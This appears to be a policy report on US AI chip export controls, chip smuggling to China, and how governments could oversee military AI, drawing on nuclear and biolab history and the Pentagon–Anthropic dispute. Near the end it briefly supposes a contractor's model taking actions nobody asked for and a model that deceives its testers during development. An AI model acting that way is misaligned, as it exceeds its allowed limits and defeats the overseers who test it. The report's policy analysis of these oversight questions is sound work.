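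The H200's score is more than three times the limit that the United States set in 2022, but China may receive few H200s under licence. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s to China, although it earned $2.4 billion there last quarter from less advanced chips.

### Estimates of smuggling

Chip smuggling is hidden, so researchers have to estimate its scale from known cases. CNAS (2025), a security think tank in Washington, used a probabilistic model to extrapolate from these and estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips entered China illegally in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. At the median, smuggled chips supplied about 10% of the training capacity that China acquired that year, with a range of 1% to 40% across the estimates.

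Epoch AI has since estimated how much AI computing power had been smuggled by the end of 2025. Indictments and press investigations pointed to diverted or missing chips equivalent to nearly 300,000 H100s. Because much smuggling goes undetected, Epoch AI's median estimate is higher, at 660,000, with a 90% confidence range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The two estimates are hard to compare because CNAS counted chips in a single year, while Epoch AI counted computing power over several.

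Epoch AI says that the documented chips equal roughly a quarter of the computing power that China bought legally or made itself. That implies a legal supply of about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. The share of China's computing power that came from smugglers would then be:

- Low estimate: 0.29 ÷ (1.2 + 0.29) ≈ 19%
- Median: 0.66 ÷ (1.2 + 0.66) ≈ 35%
- High estimate: 1.6 ÷ (1.2 + 1.6) ≈ 57%

At the high end, smugglers would have supplied more than all lawful sources combined. Some of the documented cases also rest on allegations that no court has yet tested.

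### The Megaspeed case

Many of the allegations Congress is now examining concern Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips for its data centres. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes how American prosecutors charged three people in March 2026 with diverting servers to China. An indictment in December names two of them again and adds Shuwei Shao, a Chinese citizen. Prosecutors accuse Shao of ordering servers through his own companies to hide that the real buyers were Megaspeed and customers in China.

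The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) calls this a multibillion-dollar conspiracy and says some customers had ties to the Chinese military. One defendant is awaiting trial and the other two are fugitives. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

According to AFP's *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026), prosecutors say the group sent the real servers to China and then used replicas to get through American inspections. An inspector who only counts boxes might miss the replicas, but they could not pass the kind of signed location check described earlier because they have no secret key.

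At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, reversed his long-standing denial that the company's most advanced chips were reaching China illegally. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that he said he had learned in 2024 that the government was investigating Megaspeed. Nvidia later found that Megaspeed did not want it to look into some of the chips in its data centres, and put the company on a no-sell list in June 2025. The charges against Shao came another eighteen months later, by which time a smuggled chip could have done a great deal of training.

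Huang also maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls; *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports both statements. The two claims are compatible, because a company can lawfully sell servers to a buyer in Singapore, and the buyer or a middleman can then break the law by sending them on. Huang told the senators that Nvidia could not control how its chips moved through the supply chain and was learning about some of Megaspeed's affiliates from the press. A know-your-customer duty would target this weakness.

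Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, asked whether companies could be entrusted with such technology "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The committee is also examining the government's role, and authorised a subpoena for Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, in case he did not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

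### Who enforces the rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security has a small budget for this work. Congress gave it $191 million for 2025 and about $235 million for 2026. Its roughly 500 to 600 employees also handle the thousands of other items on the control list, from machine tools to chemicals. At the H100's launch price, the bureau's entire 2026 budget would buy about 7,000 chips, or 1% of the number in Epoch AI's median estimate. In 2025 a single officer posted abroad was reportedly responsible for all of Southeast Asia, through which many of the suspected shipments passed.

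American Compass' *Protecting American AI Dominance from China’s Globalization Playbook* recommends that Congress give the bureau more resources for enforcement. This would probably help most with visits to foreign data centres, which take time and local knowledge. Extra inspectors would help less with a well-made replica or a company that rents its chips lawfully.

### Renting chips abroad

Chinese developers can get computing power without smuggling chips by using data centres in other countries. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian trade report that cites the South China Morning Post, puts the computing power that China uses remotely at the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026 and forecasts 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is about half the AI computing power inside China at the end of 2025, if Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggling is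 right.

Export controls handle the remote rental of chips badly because officials designed them for goods that cross a border, and a rented chip stays where it is. At the December hearing, Scott described renting as a way round the controls, despite the Commerce Department's rules on remote access.

The United States has more influence over rented chips than over smuggled ones. The provider can end the rental contract, officials can ask for its records, and it may want to buy more American chips. But ending the contract will not recover a finished model that the developer has already copied to China.

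### Horinger and Colossus 2

CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that the controls should be judged by the gap in AI computing power, because chips are only a means to advanced AI. One of the more concrete comparisons comes from Epoch AI's *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), which used satellite images to study a campus in Inner Mongolia that belongs to Huawei, China's largest designer of AI chips. Cottier and Bye counted the cooling units on and around the buildings and estimated how much heat these could remove, and from that how much power the computers inside could use. Four buildings had enough cooling for AI servers, with a combined capacity of 286 megawatts. Moving fans and what looked like water vapour suggested that some were running.

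Satellite images don't show which chips are in a building, so Cottier and Bye inferred the type from Huawei's sales, assuming chips go into use four months after Huawei sells them. They estimate that about 113,000 Huawei chips are running at Horinger, with computing power equal to 81,000 H100s (90% range: 36,000 to 141,000). The largest AI data centre in the world, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much computing power. Only two of the other Chinese sites they reviewed were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

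Comparing the biggest data centres doesn't show how much computing power each country has in total, but estimates of chip production also put China behind the United States. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, a quarter of Nvidia's output. Huawei's newest chip is about one-seventh as fast as Nvidia's B300. On these figures, Huawei would add roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to remain about four years behind until 2030.

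Other analysts have reached similar figures. CFR, the American foreign-policy think tank, estimated Huawei's production at about 5% of Nvidia's computing power in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027, even with deliberately generous assumptions. The number of Huawei chips would grow fivefold over those years, but Nvidia would grow faster. IFP, cited in testimony from the Hudson Institute, expects Huawei to make only 1% to 2% as much computing capacity as the United States in 2026. All of these groups support or work closely on export controls, though their production figures come from different calculations.

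The controls on chip-making machines probably explain more of Huawei's position than the controls on chips. Huawei's manufacturing partner, SMIC, cannot buy the lithography machines that print the densest circuits, so it fits fewer transistors into the same area than TSMC does. Somala and Bye do not expect Chinese replacements for these machines to have much effect until after 2030. Huawei can make its chips bigger, but bigger chips cost more and have more defects. It also plans to connect 8,192 chips in one system, which means accepting slower communication between distant chips. It hopes to stack layers of processing circuits from 2030, about two years after Nvidia is expected to.

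Chips are easier to smuggle than advanced lithography machines. A server works as soon as someone plugs it in, but a lithography machine fills a room, and its owner depends on the maker for parts and repairs.

### What China would have had without the controls

The effect of export controls on China's supply of AI chips depends on how many its companies would have bought without them. Before 2022, China provided roughly 20% to 25% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. If it had ended up with a fifth of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide by the end of 2025, it would have had about 4 million. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggling puts China's total at about 1.9 million, which would mean the controls cut its computing power by roughly half. The cut would be 30% with the high estimate of smuggling and more than 60% with the low one.

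The assumed share of a fifth could easily be too high. Brookings notes that Chinese developers, particularly start-ups, are short of capital as well as chips. Alibaba, one of the largest Chinese investors in AI, plans to spend a little over $53 billion in three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. If a lack of money had limited China to a tenth of the world's chips without the controls, it would have had 2 million, almost exactly the number it had with them.

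Chinese companies' statements suggest that the controls matter. Leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly called limited access to advanced chips a major constraint, according to the Hudson Institute's testimony. Smuggling on this scale also shows that Chinese buyers could afford more chips than they were getting lawfully. The controls also make chips more expensive, because smugglers charge for the risk they take. A cut of between a third and a half in China's supply of advanced chips seems plausible, but the evidence doesn't rule out a much smaller effect.

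The controls have also given Chinese customers a reason to buy from Huawei. Without them, Huawei might have had to compete with Nvidia for every large order in China, and its market would have been smaller. It might also have made better chips, because it could have used TSMC's best production lines, which it lost under earlier American restrictions.

Export controls have affected Chinese models less than Chinese hardware. The computing power used in frontier training runs grows fivefold each year, so a fourteenfold gap between the largest American and Chinese data centres represents about 20 months of growth. Chinese models trail American ones by several months or more, according to Brookings. The gap in models is probably smaller partly because Chinese developers rent chips, copy the outputs of American models, and use training methods that need less computing power. They have invested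 heavily in these methods because chips are scarce.

That lag could grow if the United States closes these other routes. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a commentator's newsletter, notes that the US government and American AI labs acted against smuggling, foreign rentals and copying at the same time in November 2026. He describes the American lead growing from three to six months to nine months. It is too early to tell whether he is right, and if he is, the longer lead could not be credited to the chip rules alone.

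### The defence bill of December 2026

Congress is trying to close several gaps through its annual defence bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), which appeared on 8 December, contains three chip measures. Lawmakers left a similar measure, the Gain AI Act, out of the previous year's bill after Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support, as The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) recounts. This time the Megaspeed allegations and Huang's undisclosed relationship with a former Megaspeed executive helped the measures' supporters. American officials accuse the executive of links to Chinese intelligence, which China denies.

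The AI Overwatch Act would stop sales of chips as capable as Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. The January 2026 rule does not allow Blackwell sales to China either, so the main change is that the president could no longer loosen the restriction alone. Congress would also get 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department would have to require licences for remote access.

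The MATCH Act covers chip-making machines, particularly those from ASML and Tokyo Electron, and would give allied governments 150 days to bring their own controls into line with American ones. Chris McGuire, a former official on President Biden's National Security Council, told Shepardson and Freifeld that negotiators had softened the bill. It would still ban the use of American technology in exports of several important tools that China can buy today. The original version would have barred companies such as ASML from servicing restricted machines in China, but the current one would allow it with American permission. ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its revenue this year, so the Dutch government has a strong reason to resist a wider ban. The third measure is the Chip Security Act, with its tracking requirements.

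The package is not yet law. When the text appeared, the House could have voted on it within days, but the Senate and the president would still have had to approve it. China's government had already denounced the measures in July as a threat to global supply chains, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026).

### A test of the country, not of the training

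Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports all three bills, described their aim as sending China no chips and no equipment to make them, and tagging any chip that leaves the United States. None of these measures applies to chips that stay in the United States, whatever their owner trains on them. Colossus 2, for example, has the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100s.

Foreign buyers are asked who they are and where the chips will go, but rarely whether their models are safe. If a Chinese company with no military ties got a licence for H200s, kept every chip in the declared building and trained a model that can help people make biological weapons, it could publish the model without breaking any condition meant to prevent diversion.

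The controls may still reduce the danger by limiting how many frontier models China can train. But a gap in computing power does little to stop China from training any one model. If Huawei's chips worked at the 40% efficiency assumed earlier for H100s, Horinger could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the usual American threshold, in about 36 days. Even at the bottom of Cottier and Bye's range, it would need less than three months.

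When AI chips are scarce, export controls may not reduce the total number in use worldwide. CNAS (2026) argues that every chip that goes to China is one fewer for American companies and their allies. Equally, every chip kept out of China is one more for them. If Nvidia sells a server to a data centre in Texas because it cannot sell it to one in Shanghai, the same amount of training takes place under a different government, and whether that is safer depends on the rules that apply in Texas.

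Supporters of the controls reply that an American lead gives developers time to be cautious. Anthropic wants tighter limits on Chinese developers' access to computing power so that democracies have a commanding lead by 2028. The company would benefit from weaker competitors, but the argument has some merit, because a developer nine months ahead could spend three months on testing and still be ahead. The export rules don't require it to do so, however, and it may be more worried about an American rival three weeks behind.

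Congress could add safety duties to the export control system. The Commerce Department already classifies chips by performance, licenses sellers and investigates buyers. It would need a new law to do the same for domestic sales, because its current powers cover exports and certain dealings abroad. If domestic rules counted each customer's total computing power instead of each chip's speed, as the chip-hour proposal would, they could also close the gap that Nvidia exploited with the A800 and the H20.

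## Whether a government can regulate its own programmes

An official who investigated a defence ministry's AI would usually answer to the same president or prime minister as the people under investigation, whereas a Commerce Department official who investigates Nvidia's customers does not work for them. If the regulator wanted to hold back a model that the generals wanted to use, the president or prime minister would decide, and might already have ordered the army to adopt it.

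Fines also deter a ministry less than a company. A company's owners lose profit when a regulator fines it, but a ministry pays with money from the legislature, and if the fine goes to the treasury, the government has only moved money between its own accounts. Secrecy makes violations harder to detect, because reporters, competitors and injured customers expose a lot of corporate wrongdoing, and few of them can get inside a classified facility.

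The United States has met all these problems before, in its nuclear weapons plants and in military laboratories that handle dangerous germs.

### The Atomic Energy Commission's two jobs

The Atomic Energy Commission took over the wartime bomb programme in 1947. It owned the weapons plants and paid companies such as General Electric and Dow Chemical to run them. In 1954 Congress let private firms build nuclear power stations, and told the commission both to license them and to encourage the industry. From 1961 separate staffs handled licensing and promotion, but both reported to the same five commissioners. By the early 1970s, some scientists at the commission's own laboratories were publicly questioning whether the emergency cooling systems in new reactors would work.

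The Atomic Energy Commission required nuclear power stations to have a licence, but not its own weapons plants. It wrote the plants' safety rules, checked whether they complied and also set their production targets, so a manager who stopped work to fix a leak risked missing a target set by the same body that enforced the safety rules.

Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974. A new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing, while the weapons plants went to a research agency that became part of the Department of Energy in 1977. The new regulator got authority over a few government sites, mainly for storing highly radioactive waste, but not over most weapons sites. Congress had fixed the conflict of interest in civilian power but not in weapons production. An AI law that gave a new agency authority over OpenAI but let the Pentagon supervise its own models would leave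 much the same conflict in the government's own programmes.

### Hanford and Rocky Flats

Hanford, in Washington State, made plutonium from 1944. In December 1949 its operators deliberately released about 8,000 curies of radioactive iodine in one night to test equipment for detecting Soviet plants. The Three Mile Island accident of 1979 released roughly 20 curies of it. People living near Hanford learned of the experiment in 1986, after local campaigners and journalists pressed the Energy Department to release 19,000 pages of records. The site also has 177 underground tanks of radioactive waste, from which about a million gallons have leaked into the soil. Cleaning up Hanford will probably cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

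The Rocky Flats plant, near Denver, made plutonium cores for nuclear bombs. After a large fire there in 1969, scientists from outside the plant took soil samples and found plutonium beyond its boundary. The Atomic Energy Commission confirmed their results but said that most of the plutonium came from leaking drums, a leak it had not told the neighbours about.

The government eventually had to raid its own factory at Rocky Flats, which agents from the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency searched in June 1989 for evidence of environmental crimes. Rockwell, the contractor running it, pleaded guilty in 1992 and paid $18.5 million. The grand jury also wanted to charge individuals, including Energy Department employees, but prosecutors refused.

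Secrecy and the Cold War explain some of this. Managers believed the country could lose a war if it ran short of plutonium, and some of the waste practices were common in private industry at the time. But private industry had to change sooner. The Energy Department argued that the Atomic Energy Act exempted its plants from the federal hazardous waste law, until two environmental groups sued over a plant at Oak Ridge and won in 1984.

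Even then, states could not easily punish a federal plant. In 1992 the Supreme Court held that Ohio could not fine the Department of Energy for past violations at a uranium plant, because Congress had not clearly consented to such fines. Later that year Congress consented to fines for hazardous waste violations. A state's fine does take money out of the federal budget, and a governor does not work for the president. But Congress would have to give states this power for AI, and the FRONTIER Act would reduce their role.

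### A board that recommends

In 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, with five members whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms. Its staff can enter weapons plants, read classified documents and stay on site permanently. When the board finds a problem, it sends a recommendation to the Secretary of Energy, who must accept or reject it publicly. If the danger is severe and imminent, the board also tells the president. It cannot license a plant, fine anyone or order a shutdown.

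Secretaries have accepted most of the recommendations but have not always acted on them quickly. In 1994 the board warned that plutonium and other materials had been sitting in unsafe containers since weapons production stopped. The department agreed and drew up a plan, but by 2000 it had fallen so far behind that the board issued another recommendation on the same subject.

The board also depends on the department for access to facilities and documents. In 2018 the department issued an order that narrowed which ones the board could see. The board objected, and Congress, which was still following the issue, rewrote the law the following year to protect the board's access. The board needed that support because an agency that dislikes its overseer can make the overseer's work harder without formally defying it.

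An equivalent board for military AI would need engineers with security clearances who could read a model's test results, question its builders and run their own tests. The board could fairly easily show that a laboratory had skipped a test, but it would find it harder to make a secretary act on advice he or she had accepted. If the secretary did nothing for six years, the model would probably be obsolete by then.

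### The attempt to bring in an outside regulator

The Energy Department once proposed to stop regulating its own safety. An advisory committee concluded in 1995 that outsiders should regulate nearly all the department's nuclear sites, and the following year Secretary Hazel O'Leary said the department would ask Congress to transfer the job to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in stages. The two agencies tested outside regulation at three sites: a laboratory in Berkeley, a radiochemical centre at Oak Ridge and a storage pool for used fuel at Savannah River.

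The commission thought the pilots had shown that it could do the work without major difficulty. But the department concluded that the change would cost too much for an uncertain gain, and Secretary Bill Richardson dropped the plan in 1999. The safety board had also opposed transferring the defence sites to a new regulator, which would have duplicated some of the board's work.

Cost was a real problem because many of the buildings dated from the 1940s and 1950s and were not designed to meet modern licensing standards. But Congress required a commission licence for one new defence project, a plant to turn surplus plutonium into reactor fuel, and the commission authorised its construction in 2005. The plant later failed because of cost and delays. The comparison suggests that a government can bring in an outside regulator more easily before it builds a facility than after. Most military AI systems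 are new, which is a reason to decide early who regulates them.

Since 1988, the US Department of Energy has been able to fine its contractors for breaking nuclear safety rules, but the law at first exempted several non-profit laboratories, including Los Alamos. The department calculated what Los Alamos would have owed, then waived the fine. In 2005, Congress replaced the full exemption with a cap on what such laboratories pay.

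### Military germ laboratories

Biological research has a stronger system. The Federal Select Agent Program covers laboratories that hold any of several dozen dangerous pathogens and toxins, such as anthrax and Ebola. It is run by two civilian agencies, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and a branch of the Department of Agriculture. Laboratories, including military ones, must register, submit their staff to FBI checks and admit inspectors.

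The inspectors can stop work. In July 2019 the CDC suspended research on these agents at the Army's main biodefence laboratory, at Fort Detrick in Maryland, partly because of problems with how it decontaminated its waste water. In November the laboratory got permission to restart some of the work. The CDC and the Army both answer to the president, but the CDC is outside the military chain of command, and the statute set out its duties.

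The programme failed badly at Dugway Proving Ground, an Army site in Utah. Dugway grew anthrax, irradiated it to kill the spores and sent it to other laboratories, which used it to develop detection equipment. In May 2015 a private company in Maryland found live spores in a sample. An investigation then showed that Dugway had been sending out live spores for about a decade. They had reached nearly 200 laboratories, counting those that received samples second-hand, in every American state and several other countries, but nobody fell ill.

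Inspectors had visited Dugway many times, but their rules focused on live agents. The rules largely stopped applying to a batch once Dugway declared it dead, and they did not then set detailed standards for proving that the irradiation had worked. When the Army tested 33 of the batches in Dugway's stock, 17 contained live spores. New rules in 2017 required laboratories to validate their methods for killing such agents.

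A research exemption for AI might make a comparable mistake by exempting any model that its own laboratory had classed as harmless. Dugway's staff missed the surviving spores because their tests were too weak, not because they were hiding anything, and a laboratory could miss a dangerous ability in a model for the same reason. An outside regulator could reduce this risk by testing some of the models that laboratories had declared safe, as the Maryland company did with the anthrax.

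The programme has its own conflict of interest, because the CDC and the Department of Agriculture also run laboratories that it inspects. The two agencies address this partly by leading the inspections of each other's laboratories. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, said in 2017 that the programme was still not fully independent.

### The Pentagon's responsible-AI office

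Military AI has nothing like the Select Agent Program. The Pentagon supervises its own systems through an approach it calls Responsible AI. In 2022 it assigned its offices 64 tasks, such as developing testing tools and training staff. In GAO's October 2026 audit, *Artificial Intelligence*, Oliverio reports that 29 of the 64 tasks (45%) were unfinished by April 2026. Seven of the ten posts in the division that leads the work were vacant, and officials told the auditors they were unlikely to fill them while the office restructured.

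The council that should coordinate this work did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. Officials said other priorities, including guidance on generative AI, had taken up their time. Staff in four parts of the department told the auditors that during the gap they had run into problems the council could have helped with. The council has since resumed meeting, but has no charter that sets how often it must meet. The office above it has also moved down the hierarchy. Its chief used to report to the deputy secretary of defence, but since August 2025 has reported to the under secretary for research and engineering, whose main job is to develop new technology.

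The auditors also surveyed ten parts of the department about one AI system each. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) gives the answers:

- Four respondents said that none of the system's requirements matched the department's responsible-AI principles.
- Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor its outputs after deployment.
- Four said that their offices had not identified any operational risks.

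The ten systems are a small sample of the 378 the department had counted by February 2026, and GAO warned against generalising from them. Some answers also point to practical obstacles. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a Marine Corps respondent said the responsible-AI tools did not work on classified networks, and an Air Force respondent said suppliers revealed too little about their models.

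The Pentagon accepted GAO's two recommendations, to give the council a charter and to deal with the staff shortage, but GAO can't force it to carry them out. GAO had earlier asked for a timetable for identifying the Pentagon's AI workforce, and had received no new information on that by September 2025.

### Rules that a president or secretary can withdraw

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy that put the Pentagon on what GAO calls a "wartime footing". It directed every part of the department to adopt AI faster and redefined responsible AI to mean, among other things, using models without usage policies that could limit lawful military applications. Hegseth argued in it that moving too slowly was riskier than imperfectly aligned AI, and he set up a board that could waive internal requirements that slowed adoption. He is entitled to make that judgement, and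 in a war he might be right, but the strategy shows that an internal rule gives little protection when the person who can waive it is also responsible for speeding up adoption.

President Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024 had the same weakness. The memorandum and its accompanying framework told defence and intelligence agencies to list their high-impact AI systems, assess their risks and appoint officials to oversee them. They also banned some uses, such as removing human control over the decision to launch nuclear weapons. The memorandum carried out part of Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. He also told officials to review everything agencies had done under the order, and to suspend or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy. The president can withdraw any part of the memorandum that survives.

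Congress has passed few rules of its own. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) notes that Congress has not legislated on the Pentagon's use of AI models or their reliability. A Pentagon directive requires autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders can use "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The defence secretary can change the directive but must tell the defence committees within 30 days and explain why. The Pentagon must also send Congress a yearly report on lethal autonomous weapons until the end of 2029.

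### The Minab inquiry

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school and its grounds in the Iranian town of Minab. More than 150 people died, at least 123 of them children, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a newsletter article summarising a Bloomberg investigation. The officials Bloomberg cites blamed faulty intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI.

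Bloomberg also reported that Maven, the Pentagon's system for finding objects and targets in imagery, had recommended the site. Palantir, which supplies Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that the retired general David Petraeus believes a human made the final decision. These accounts can all be true. Old images would mislead a human analyst as well as a program, and a person who approves a recommendation without time to check it has still made the decision. Only the full inquiry could show which failures mattered most.

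The Pentagon has not published its report on the strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Investigators began work in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Members of Congress asked for the results in July, according to Stewart and Ali's *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026). Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) recounts an October report by Bloomberg that the document had been almost finished for months. Bloomberg also reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff it would not appear until after the election on 3 November. Newsweek reported that it was still unpublished on 26 November, almost nine months after the strike.

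The department may have good reasons to keep parts of the inquiry secret, since a full account could help an enemy hide from Maven or feed it false information, but it could still publish the rest. The suspected motive for the delay is political, and secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether politics or security is the real reason. The FRONTIER Act would require companies, but not the Pentagon, to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, though companies could take much longer to explain the cause.

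### Who can check the Pentagon from outside

The available tools differ mainly in whether they can stop a system or only report on it.

| Tool | Power over a military AI system | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector general | Investigates and reports | The president can dismiss the inspector |
| Congress | Withholds money or passes a law | Needs votes, and often the president's signature |
| Courts | Can order an agency to stop | Someone has to know enough to sue |
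| Independent board | Investigates and recommends | The agency can delay, or limit access |
| Reports by contractors | Inform the Pentagon about models it buys | Do not cover models it builds |
| Prior approval by Congress | Blocks listed uses until a law permits them | Congress may be too slow or too divided |
| Developers' contract terms | Forbid certain uses | The Pentagon can change supplier |

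Inspectors general work inside departments but also report to Congress. In November 2024 the Pentagon's inspector general (DoD OIG) found that the department's AI office was late with its policy and with the plan for carrying out its AI strategy, which had left other offices confused about who was responsible for what. Inspectors general can see classified records that reporters cannot. But the law lets the defence secretary block an investigation that touches on sensitive operations or intelligence, provided that Congress is told. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen others without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors.

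Courts are harder to dismiss, and environmental groups sued the Energy Department successfully. Residents near Rocky Flats could have their soil tested for contamination, but secrecy makes it harder to gather evidence for a suit over government AI. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court threw out a challenge to a surveillance law because the people suing could not show that the government would intercept their messages. Someone who suspected that a military model had put them on a watch list would have the same difficulty.

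Boards last longer when a statute creates them. President Biden created the Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated major hacks, by order alone, and the Trump administration dismissed its members in January 2025 while they were examining a Chinese attack on American telephone companies. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*, reports that a new board was proposed in Congress after a series of technology outages. If the new board resembled its predecessor, it would study incidents after they happened, so it might help with a case like Minab but would not approve a model before use.

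### Contract terms and the Anthropic dispute

A developer can also use its contract to limit what the government does with its model. Anthropic did this in July 2025, in a deal that made Claude the first frontier model cleared for classified networks, according to Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm. The contract ruled out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic argued that current AI was not reliable enough for such weapons and that domestic mass surveillance violated basic rights.

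The Pentagon tried to remove the terms after about seven months. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. That month American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in an operation that reportedly used Claude. An Anthropic executive asked about the model's role, and the Pentagon took the question as a sign that the company might cut off its access. Anthropic said this was a misunderstanding. On 24 February Hegseth gave the company three days to accept the new term. It refused, and President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products. In March the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two different laws, which also restricted contractors' use of Claude in their work for the military.

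The courts have split over the government's two designations of Anthropic. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down one designation and blocked the government-wide ban. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. In September the appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). It was interpreting a broader statute, which covers the risk that someone might "manipulate" a product so that it stops working.

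Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) sets out the court's reasoning. Anthropic argued that it had no way to switch Claude off remotely. The majority replied that the company shapes each new version through training and that the Pentagon can't keep using old ones forever. It accepted that Anthropic's intentions were noble but held that the statute did not require a bad motive. Judge Henderson, dissenting, thought that "manipulate" implied deception, so an honest restriction in a contract did not count. She warned that the next supplier would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Writing in late November, Morse thought the court would probably agree to do so (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

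The Pentagon has a serious argument. Voters did not choose Anthropic's executives, and a commander needs to know that a tool will work during an operation. A company could also choose worse limits than Anthropic's, or drop good ones to win an order. But "any lawful use" protects the public only as far as the law does, and Congress has written very little law on military AI models. By May the Pentagon had signed with eight other companies on terms of "lawful operational use". A contract can therefore restrain the government while the supplier offers something unavailable elsewhere, but the restraint weakens as competitors catch up.

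### What contractors would have to report

Senators Banks and Gillibrand's bill, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, would leave the Pentagon free to decide how to use a model but give it more information about what it had bought. According to Vincent, the bill sets two deadlines besides those for the 72-hour incident reports and 90-day certificates. The defence secretary would have 180 days after the bill became law to issue the detailed rules. Contractors would then have seven days to report a serious vulnerability or worrying behaviour in a model after discovering that the problem was material.

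A developer could delay the start of the seven-day period by taking a long time to decide whether a problem was material. A more basic limitation is that the reports go to the Pentagon, which is the developer's customer. If a contractor warned that its model sometimes took actions nobody had asked for, the Pentagon could keep using the model without telling the public. The bill would probably help most against theft and sabotage, which both the Pentagon and the public want to prevent. Lawmakers could make it more useful for safety by requiring that copies of the reports go to the defence committees or to a board whose staff have security clearances.

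### Approval by Congress before deployment

The Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* proposes a much stronger check, modelled on the Senate's power to confirm senior officials. It argues that if one AI system could do the work of a whole department, its design would matter at least as much as who runs the department. The check would also help make up for the loss of human staff who might refuse an illegal order.

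Congress would first list "Protected Use Cases", which might include criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and the use of troops at home. Using AI in these areas would be illegal by default. To use a system in one of them, the president would send Congress a description of the system, its test results, its safeguards and its permitted operators. Congress could negotiate changes and approve that system by passing an ordinary law, perhaps with an expiry date. Officials who knowingly broke the ban, and companies that knowingly helped them, could face criminal charges.

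The default ban would require the president to get Congress's approval before deploying a system. At present, if the president vetoed a bill to stop a deployment, Congress would need two-thirds of both chambers to override the veto. Under the proposal, the president would need a majority in both chambers, and usually 60 votes in the Senate, so 41 senators could block the system by refusing to end debate.

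The main danger is that a divided Congress might block a useful tool for years, or that Congress might approve a bad one because the president's party controlled both chambers. The Institute for Law & AI accepts that gridlock is a reasonable worry, and would give Congress its own office of AI experts, with separate staff for each party and computers that could handle classified systems. It also points out that Congress already decides in detail which weapons to buy.

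The proposal's suggested list is mostly domestic, so it would not have covered the use of Maven against targets in Iran. The proposal would also approve in advance the development and testing of AI for protected uses, because officials can't describe a system to Congress before they have built one. This makes sense for the abuse of power that the proposal is meant to prevent, since officials can't use a prototype to arrest people while it stays in the laboratory. The proposal would do much less about a model that deceives its testers or that spies steal during development, and a laboratory could keep such a model in testing for years. A regulator would need access to the laboratory during that time and the power to stop work, which the CDC used at Fort Detrick.

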